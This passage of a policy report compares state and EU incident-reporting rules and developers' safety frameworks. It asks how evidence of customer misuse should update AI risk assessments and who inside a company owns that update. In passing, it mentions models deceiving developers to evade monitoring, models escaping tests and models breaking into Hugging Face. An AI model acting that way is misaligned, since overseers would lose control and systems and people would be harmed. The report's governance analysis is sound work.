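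New York kept a much shorter deadline for incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company therefore can't gain time by leaving its internal inquiry open. If a developer discovered a qualifying incident at noon on 1 March, its New York report would be due at noon on 4 March and its California report by 16 March.

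The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. Developers need this office's agreement to submit summaries on internal use on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they set the schedule themselves. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's office can also make rules. According to the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency", such as requiring information after a critical safety incident. The office could probably use this power to ask a developer whether an incident had changed its risk assessment. It might also be able to demand summaries of customer misuse that falls short of a critical safety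 incident, although a developer could object that this goes beyond what the legislature intended. California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. A separate California agency must recommend changes each year to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not to the definition of an incident.

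Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Large developers must have a Framework from 1 January 2028.

From the same date, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with their duties on Frameworks and transparency, and how good their internal controls are. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to require "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", but auditors do not have to judge whether a model is safe or whether an estimate of risk is correct.

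The audit could still matter for misuse evidence. Compliance includes following the Framework, and auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. If a Framework lists a new criminal method as a reason for a review, the auditor can ask for the investigators' findings and check whether a review took place. If it lists no such reason, the auditor may have little to check. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

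### Why most misuse falls outside the laws

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
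4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

When a customer simply asks a model for help with a crime, this normally counts as a critical safety incident only if a catastrophic risk materialises. Such a risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or carried out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft.

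The condition about human oversight excludes much criminal hacking, however large the losses. On a plain reading, a criminal who chooses the targets and directs the model is providing the oversight, so the attack is not legally a catastrophic risk. It may become one if the criminal hands the work to an AI agent and stops supervising it. The laws do not define how much supervision counts as "meaningful", and this will matter more as attackers delegate more of the work. Investigators should therefore record who made each decision during an attack.

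The definition also excludes failed attempts, such as when a developer catches a customer trying to make a biological weapon and closes the account before anyone is hurt. The 24-hour rule does not cover these attempts either, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A single murder that a customer planned with a model's help would not normally count as one.

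Attempts to misuse AI have already influenced policy. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued in September 2026, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". SB 53 did not require developers to report those attempts if they caused no harm.

None of the three laws imposes a general duty to look for misuse comparable to post-market monitoring under the EU Code. Frameworks must explain how developers identify critical safety incidents, but a company can identify those without searching for lesser crimes.

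### One extortion case under four sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, criminals use a model to break into 17 firms in Europe and the United States, copy their files and threaten to publish them unless the firms pay. Nobody is hurt, and the firms lose $10 million in total. The criminals pick the targets and approve each ransom demand themselves. The model's developer is a large company that has signed the EU Code, and on 1 March 2027 its investigators work out what happened.

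| Rules | Is there a trigger? | Deadline | Recipient | Does a reassessment follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: incident report | Probably, for serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 March for property harm, 6 March for a breach | AI Office | The developer must investigate the causes to inform its assessment |
| EU Code: Model Report | Yes, if the case materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | "A reasonable amount of time", then five business days after the update is confirmed | AI Office | Yes, a full assessment |
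| SB 53 (California) | No | None | None | Only if the developer's Framework requires it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | None | None | Only if the developer's Framework requires it |
| Illinois law | No | None | None | Only if the developer's Framework requires it (from 2028) |

The EU results depend on judgement. The developer could argue that losses averaging about $590,000 per firm are not serious harm to property, or that its threat model already anticipated this sort of extortion. That position would be harder to defend if the Model Report had assumed that such criminals could manage only two or three victims.

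The losses in this case are only 1% of the $1 billion threshold in the three states. Even losses of $2 billion would probably not qualify, because people directed the model throughout. The developer could also argue that the 17 break-ins are separate incidents, each with its own losses, since the laws do not define a "single incident". Falls in the victims' share prices would not count towards the threshold, because the laws exclude them from property damage.

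The EU procedure could still have consequences in California. If the new assessment led the developer to materially change the Framework it publishes there, it would have 30 days under SB 53 to publish and justify the change. If the developer responded by retraining the model heavily enough to count as a substantial modification, it would also need a new transparency report. A compliance team therefore needs to check the state rules once when it understands the case and again when it decides how to respond.

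### Proposals to widen the triggers

Two publications in November 2026 argued for building on the existing laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to reduce this problem by trusting companies to design their own risk management and letting government verify their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach for the state.

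Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect early choices, including how incident reports are sorted, to shape the state's approach for years. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one writer now at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI.

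California's Government Operations Agency published more far-reaching recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. It would expand incident reporting and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

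Two laws from September support independent verification. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations would go further by making independent verification compulsory. If verifiers keep working after a model's release, they could check whether its risk assessment reflects the misuse investigators have since found, which no state official now has a regular occasion to do.

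The recommendations are not law. Newsom vetoed tougher rules two years before he ordered this work (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and he leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The published list does not specify which further incidents companies would have to report. Legislators could add failed weapons attempts and large criminal campaigns, or only more incidents in which models escape from tests. The state cites such escapes as a reason for acting.

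Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence about risk, which supports including misuse, because the law leaves out most of the evidence that developers collect. Developers publish threat reports voluntarily, so the state learns most from companies that choose to publish and little from those that don't. Wider reporting would also help the state check what companies claim about their models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

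The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53 with building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a good argument against prescribing technical safeguards for events nobody has seen, but a weaker one against reporting misuse, because extortion with AI is a demonstrated risk, while the mass-casualty attacks in the law's definition remain hypothetical.

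Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that developers cannot and should not manage the risks alone, and that every industry using AI must help. In the extortion case, better security at the 17 firms might well have prevented more harm than any change to the developer's assessment. But the firms cannot see the conversations in which the criminals planned the attacks. Although a hospital or bank can report its losses to its own regulator, someone would still need to obtain the developer's account of what happened.

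The practical objections are harder to answer. If every large developer reported each case separately, and each had about as many as Anthropic's 832 cyber bans in a year, the few that matter could get lost. Wider reporting could also reward companies that hardly look for misuse, as could a numerical trigger for new assessments. A duty to monitor would reduce the incentive not to look, particularly if auditors checked that companies were complying.

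Large developers already send summaries every three months, and legislators could avoid much of the volume by requiring these to cover misuse by customers too. At Anthropic's rate, each summary would cover about 208 bans. It could describe general patterns and give details only of new methods and the most serious attempts. The agencies already have confidential channels for such documents. A summary alone would not require a developer to recalculate anything, so the law would also have to require an explanation of whether the cases had changed the developer's risk assessment and why.

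## What developers' own safety frameworks say about updating

Under the three state laws, developers' own Frameworks set most of the triggers for a new risk assessment. Anthropic's voluntary Framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to a new assessment every three to six months. It does not list any finding of misuse that would trigger an earlier one. Anthropic's misuse investigations have changed its safeguards more visibly than its published risk estimates.

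### A comparison of twelve Frameworks

In December 2025, six researchers at SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve.

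| Part of the Framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Using misuse evidence to revise an estimate belongs mostly to the first two parts, where even the combined best practices score below half. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their Frameworks mainly cover categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company with such a Framework has promised little about how it will respond when an attacker finds a path that nobody modelled. For example, the researchers found a gap at Google DeepMind between yearly updates of its risk domains and any further threat modelling after release.

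Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

The researchers recommend pairing a measurable sign of risk with a measurable sign that safeguards work. When the sign of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must meet a set level too. Evidence of misuse could serve as the sign of risk. For example, a developer might commit that if investigators find ten accounts in a quarter using its model to spread through victims' networks, its classifiers must block 95% of such requests in tests. The rule would work only if the investigators looked equally hard every quarter.

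The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for an earlier policy, since the company rewrote the whole document in February 2026 and amended it four times by July.

### Anthropic's schedule and triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its thresholds cover the same four dangers as the February Risk Report. Sabotage by AI models comes under misalignment, which means the pursuit of aims that a developer did not intend.

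Anthropic's scheduled reviews are its Risk Reports. Each must cover all publicly available models, and some that only staff can use, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The second report appeared on 14 August and covered the position on 15 July, so the third is due by mid-February 2027. If investigators had worked out the hypothetical payroll attack on 16 July, Anthropic could have waited almost seven months before addressing it in a Risk Report. The company may include events after the coverage date, but does not guarantee that it will cover them completely.

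Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports after either of two events. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is a determination that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, which starts a 30-day deadline. Neither applies if criminals find a much more damaging use for an old model. The EU Code is broader, since a material change in how people use a model can be grounds for a new assessment.

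A scheduled report can still include evidence of misuse. Besides capability tests, the report must include other evidence that Anthropic considered, "as appropriate", and any further considerations material to its analysis. These clauses allow Anthropic to use records of misuse cases but do not require it to consult them. Anthropic must also review its previous report by describing noteworthy changes to safeguards, certain decisions to use models internally, and any goals it missed. It does not have to compare its earlier estimates with what attackers later did.

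The policy lists threat intelligence among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Along with red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, it helps the company keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks. Anthropic's safeguard plans from October 2024, which are still online (Anthropic, 2026), similarly included regular classifier updates based on data from monitoring and incident response. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and extended its detection to cover their behaviour.

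The process could well end there for the payroll attack, because none of the four threat models covers criminal hacking and the policy requires no estimate that the case could correct. An attempt to make a known biological weapon would fall within a threat model, so Anthropic could use it to revise the estimate in the next Risk Report, but it would not have to produce that report any sooner. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but would have no reason to object, since waiting for the next report breaks none of them.

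### What moved the ratings in August 2026

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In its August Risk Report, the company concluded that the risk had in fact been low, which is one step higher.

The reason was the gap in classifier coverage of contractors' chats. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the chats that the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models.

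Anthropic then looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

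So the rating for February rose even though nobody had found a confirmed case. Anthropic wrote that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which makes this a missing path in the sense used earlier. The company also concluded that similar gaps were now more likely to exist. This is a sound way to update, because a search that finds nothing can support a lower estimate of the harm from one gap, while the discovery of the gap still reduces confidence in the other safeguards.

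The search may have missed some misuse, because it relied on one model to recognise dangerous biology, and a careful user might have disguised a request. Anthropic argues that the risk was very small, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this, because someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single exchange. If one answer can be enough, investigators who search for long, suspicious conversations will miss some of the most important cases.

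In the report, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to make a novel weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The overall range that thezvi quotes from the report, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, corresponds to about ten such actors.

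Because the figures multiply, evidence that moved the first from 1% to 10% would raise the total tenfold. Anthropic's September threat report includes biological misuse among its seven areas of harm, so the company has cases that might help estimate how often people try. But the actors in this threat model have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A lone user's closed account is weak evidence about such actors, and better evidence about the threat model for known weapons. thezvi considers the figures for attempts and use too low given the historical record. That record may well be a better source for them than closed accounts, at least until investigators catch a well-funded team.

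Anthropic treats cyberattacks very differently in its risk report. They have no chapter, rating or threshold of their own but drive changes throughout the report, as a security blogger points out in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In some attacks Anthropic has seen, someone used a customer's compromised account or access key against that customer's own systems, data or staff. The company caught several of these only by comparing many requests over time. It now intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even though some customers have arrangements under which it keeps nothing.

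In that case, evidence of misuse supported a safeguard change that reduced privacy, but there was no cyber risk rating to update. Anthropic's policy is about the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and most criminal hacking falls far short of that. thezvi understands this argument but still finds the omission odd. A separate cyber estimate would be useful even if the total estimated harm stayed well below catastrophe, because the company could use it to check whether longer retention had reduced harm enough to justify the loss of privacy.

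In the August report, Anthropic also raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" as a precaution, because of the same incidents in cybersecurity tests that the later system card cited. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web, senior staff had argued for and against the higher rating. The policy does not prevent Anthropic from taking a similar precaution after customers misuse a model.

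Outside reviewers can reach a different view from the same evidence. METR, an evaluation organisation, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. A similar review of the weapons chapter could test whether the estimates there account for what the threat intelligence team knows.

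### How the thresholds have changed

Evidence from use could also show that a threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic's policy ends with a changelog going back to 2023, which gives no finding of misuse as a reason for any change. Most of the reasons concern the practicalities of testing or a clearer idea of the danger. In October 2024, for example, the company had just missed its three-month deadline for a comprehensive assessment by three days. It lengthened the interval between assessments to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing.

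In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists a weapons project would otherwise need. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. In the August report, it acknowledged that its models may give those attackers significant uplift but judged that the models do not meet the new threshold. That judgement would have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

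thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case ought not to count, and should need very good evidence before loosening one. The SaferAI researchers raise a related concern, that without changelogs outsiders cannot distinguish sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Anthropic does keep a changelog, but its entry on novel weapons is a single clause. An entry naming the evidence behind the change would let readers judge whether the company had learned something about attackers or had simply found the old wording inconvenient.

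Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than it once did. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of AI development. Evidence of misuse that pushed a risk estimate over a threshold would therefore not automatically stop a release.

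### The case for a short document

Anthropic deliberately keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy short so that it focuses on the central measures against catastrophic risk. The company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents like the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) lists alongside the policy. Any update criteria that California could enforce would therefore belong in those documents, and their absence from the policy does not show that Anthropic has none.

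Detail also goes out of date. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid and that new research could make specific test methods obsolete. Publishing some details would also help attackers. The public version of Anthropic's August report omits the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring, although at least 200 employees must receive the full text. Staff may well compare misuse cases with threat models in ways that no published document describes.

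Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause in circumstances that its written commitments do not cover, and its decisions have sometimes gone beyond those commitments. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

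GovAI argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

These are good reasons to leave out detection methods and test procedures, but weaker reasons to leave out a trigger for updating, which could take one sentence and would tell attackers almost nothing. Anthropic already gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It could adopt the same deadline for a misuse case that contradicts an assumption in a Risk Report or follows a path that no threat model covers. Where necessary, it could keep the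 analysis confidential and publish a short note on whether the estimate had changed.

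## Who inside a developer is responsible for the update

A trigger has little effect unless somebody is responsible for acting on it. At a large developer, the people who find misuse usually work in threat intelligence or trust and safety, where they investigate and close accounts. Other teams, often called preparedness or red teams, test new models and write the risk assessments. Senior executives decide whether to release a model and on what terms.

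In the hypothetical payroll case, the investigator would know how criminals had reached 300 firms through one supplier, but might never have read the threat model that the case contradicts. The assessor who wrote the threat model might be busy testing the next release. The executive who approved the current model would hear about the case only if one of the other two thought it worth reporting. The old estimate could therefore stay in place even if all three did their jobs well.

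The recitals of the EU Code describe a similar problem with serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues write there that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost by the time a company realises what has happened. They therefore want companies to set up record-keeping beforehand.

### Responsibilities under the EU Code

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. It divides the work into four responsibilities:

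- **Oversight:** supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping with those processes and checking how well they work.
- **Assurance:** giving the board, or a similar independent body, grounds for confidence that the processes are adequate.

The company allocates these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors. It must describe the allocation in its Framework, and the AI Office receives the unredacted version.

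Companies can choose their own arrangement, but under the Code they are presumed to have met the measure if they follow this one. A board committee or independent council is responsible for oversight. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk and pass some duties down to their managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance. Smaller companies do not have to keep the monitoring executive separate from research and product.

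The separation addresses a conflict of interest, since a head of product whose launch depends on a low risk estimate should not be the person who calculates it. But it can also mean that one executive manages the response to a serious incident while another conducts the assessment, and Measure 8.1 does not require either to pass the case to the other. The company must still take incidents into account in its assessment, so it has to make someone responsible for getting information about them to the executive who conducts it.

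Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". Access to misuse evidence is likely to be the most difficult of these to provide, because threat intelligence teams have good reasons to restrict who can read users' conversations or tips from partners. However, an assessor who sees only a monthly count of banned accounts cannot tell whether any case contradicts the threat model. A developer could solve this by clearing one or two assessors for each type of risk to read full case files.

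Developers that need a starting point can use METR's (2025) public-domain example Framework, which has a section on allocating responsibility.

### Arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues and, in most cases, trusted outsiders comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

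The board and the Trust receive the report but have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, an exception GovAI also describes. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history.

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being responsible for the update under the policy. The officer approves release decisions based on risk assessments, makes sure the work has enough resources and interprets the policy where it is unclear. But the policy doesn't assign anyone to take cases from the threat intelligence team to the experts who draft the report. It also doesn't bar the officer from running research or product. Anthropic could still meet the Code's condition by giving the monitoring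 role to another executive.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also reverse a decision or order a different course (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). OpenAI commits in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to reassessing its safeguards "if new evidence emerges", but it could keep that commitment by improving a filter, without revising its estimate of how likely an attack is.

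OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU Code and California's law. The framework lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. It also largely adopts the Code's test for when a Model Report needs an update and a new assessment. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for oversight.

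However, the document does not name anyone who decides whether a misuse case is serious enough to require that assessment. OpenAI has an incident response plan that covers how staff judge an incident's severity, which teams they notify and how they find the cause. Afterwards, staff "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what they learned. The retrospective would be a natural time to ask whether the risk estimate was wrong, but it is optional. Seven people or groups may propose changes to the document, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel. None of the seven is specifically a threat intelligence role.

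In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead the execution of its Preparedness Framework, including its work on misuse (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025)). That person might have been the obvious one to make the update, but the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

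Both accounts describe work divided by subject, which gives most misuse cases a clear recipient. The payroll case would go to the cybersecurity lead. But OpenAI's statement mentioned no leader for harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns. OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand for this risk, so its assessment depends especially heavily on evidence of misuse. Somebody may well be responsible for it, but an outsider could not tell who from the statement.

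The Future of Life Institute quotes version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Framework, under which several internal councils could review and approve plans for responding to a risk. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would then periodically review how staff carried out the plan. The councils' duties may have changed since then, because the company issued version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The quoted passage assigns the approval of a response plan, but not the earlier job of noticing that a misuse case calls for one.

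All three companies may have internal procedures that fill these gaps. The AI Office can check this more easily than the public can, because it can ask for the companies' records.

### Which team should own the update

A developer could assign the update to the misuse team, the assessment team or an independent risk office. Published documents contain little evidence for comparing how well these arrangements work, so the case for each group depends mainly on what its staff know and what the company rewards them for.

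The misuse team could update the assessment fastest. Its investigators know the attackers' methods firsthand, and no details would get lost in a hand-over. But they would probably give too much weight to the crimes they see every day. They might raise the estimate for extortion several times while leaving the estimate for weapons unchanged, only because they had seen no weapons cases. They would also have to estimate how much misuse they fail to detect, which is awkward for a team judged by what it catches. A reviewer should be suspicious if the estimates for common crimes change every few weeks and those for rare, severe harms never do.

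Assessors are better placed to see what else in the threat model a case affects. They know how the original figures were produced and can avoid counting the same evidence twice. But release dates largely determine their workload, so a case about an older model can easily wait. They also have to admit that their earlier judgement was wrong. If every revision coincides with a launch, evidence from use is probably not prompting any of them. Anthropic comes closest to this design because its subject experts draft the Risk Reports, although the reports follow a calendar instead of the release schedule.

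An independent risk office has no launch or earlier estimate to defend. It fits the separation in the EU Code and has a parallel in aviation, where an accountable executive answers for an organisation's safety system. But the office may be too far from the evidence. TNW warns that staff can end up filing concerns with a central team instead of acting on them. Signs of these problems would be cases that stay "under review" for months, or reports that repeat an investigator's summary with no evidence that the office questioned it.

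TNW cites that weakness as a reason to put risk specialists inside the teams that build the systems, as many security organisations have done. Those specialists understand the engineering and can act on a warning quickly, but they also work for the people who want to ship the product. TNW acknowledges that under the older structure, regulators and staff could identify the team responsible for a decision. That helps considerably when someone later asks why an estimate never changed.

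A combination would probably work best. Assessors would revise the estimate because they understand the model behind it. The risk office would decide whether an update was due and set the deadline. Investigators could appeal to a board committee if they thought the office had dismissed an important case. At a company that bans hundreds of accounts a year, the risk office could not review every ban, so it would need to see only cases that contradict a written assumption or that no threat model covers. At a small developer, one person could do the risk office's job, preferably someone who does not also run research or product.

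### Incentives and candour

Staff have reasons not to raise a risk estimate. Doing so can delay a release or lead to safeguards that annoy customers, and it puts in writing that an earlier assessment was wrong. An investigator who is judged by the number of accounts they close also has little reason to spend a day checking a threat model.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, acting on internal reports and giving assessors enough independence to be unbiased. A company could also survey staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. The recitals add that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers would do well to treat revised estimates the same way, because staff will avoid revising them if doing so is taken as admitting fault.

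Anthropic's policy gives staff a formal channel for anonymously reporting suspected breaches. At least one executive who receives the reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if a report concerns the officer, a board member must also receive it. The company promises to protect staff who use the channel from retaliation, and it updates the board every quarter. The channel is for breaches, so an investigator who only thinks a number in a risk assessment is wrong needs another way to raise the concern.

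In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised wider doubts about how freely safety staff can speak. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

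The researchers dispute this. Two of them had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Korbak said the company told him, without giving details, that he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to NPR, Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

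By contrast, OpenAI told Wang it had fired her for accessing an executive's email, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

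The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment to NPR. None of the three says they were dismissed for reporting customer misuse or for asking the company to change a risk estimate, so the dispute is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who did either.

The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Before an investigation begins, a developer should decide who may share case details with which outsiders.

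The researchers also believe that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. The researchers have an interest in the dispute, but OpenAI could test their claim with the kind of anonymous survey that Measure 8.3 suggests. The measure's example on retaliation would do little to reassure those colleagues, because it mainly concerns people who give information to public authorities. METR is a private non-profit, so the example would probably not cover an employee who privately took a finding there.

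### Dividing the work on one finding

A large developer could divide the work on the payroll case as shown below. The risk officer is an executive who does not run research or product. The most important step is deciding whether an update is due, because without a named person and a deadline for that decision, the case can end when the accounts are closed. The investigator should pass on a written record of the case, and the risk officer should record the reasons for the decision even if the estimate stays the same.

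| Task | Who does it | Who checks it or hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Establish how the criminals reached the 300 firms and write up the case | Threat intelligence investigator | A second investigator |
| Close the accounts and improve the filters | Trust and safety team | Head of product, as owner of the risk |
| Decide whether the law requires an incident report, and send it | Legal team | Head of product |
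| Compare the case with the assumptions in the threat model | Cyber risk assessor, with the investigator | Risk officer |
| Decide by a fixed date whether the assessment needs an update | Risk officer | Board committee, if the investigator or assessor objects |
| Add the attack through a supplier to the threat model and revise the estimate | Cyber risk assessor | Investigator for the facts, risk officer for the reasoning |
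| Decide whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to restrict the model | Chief executive | Board committee |
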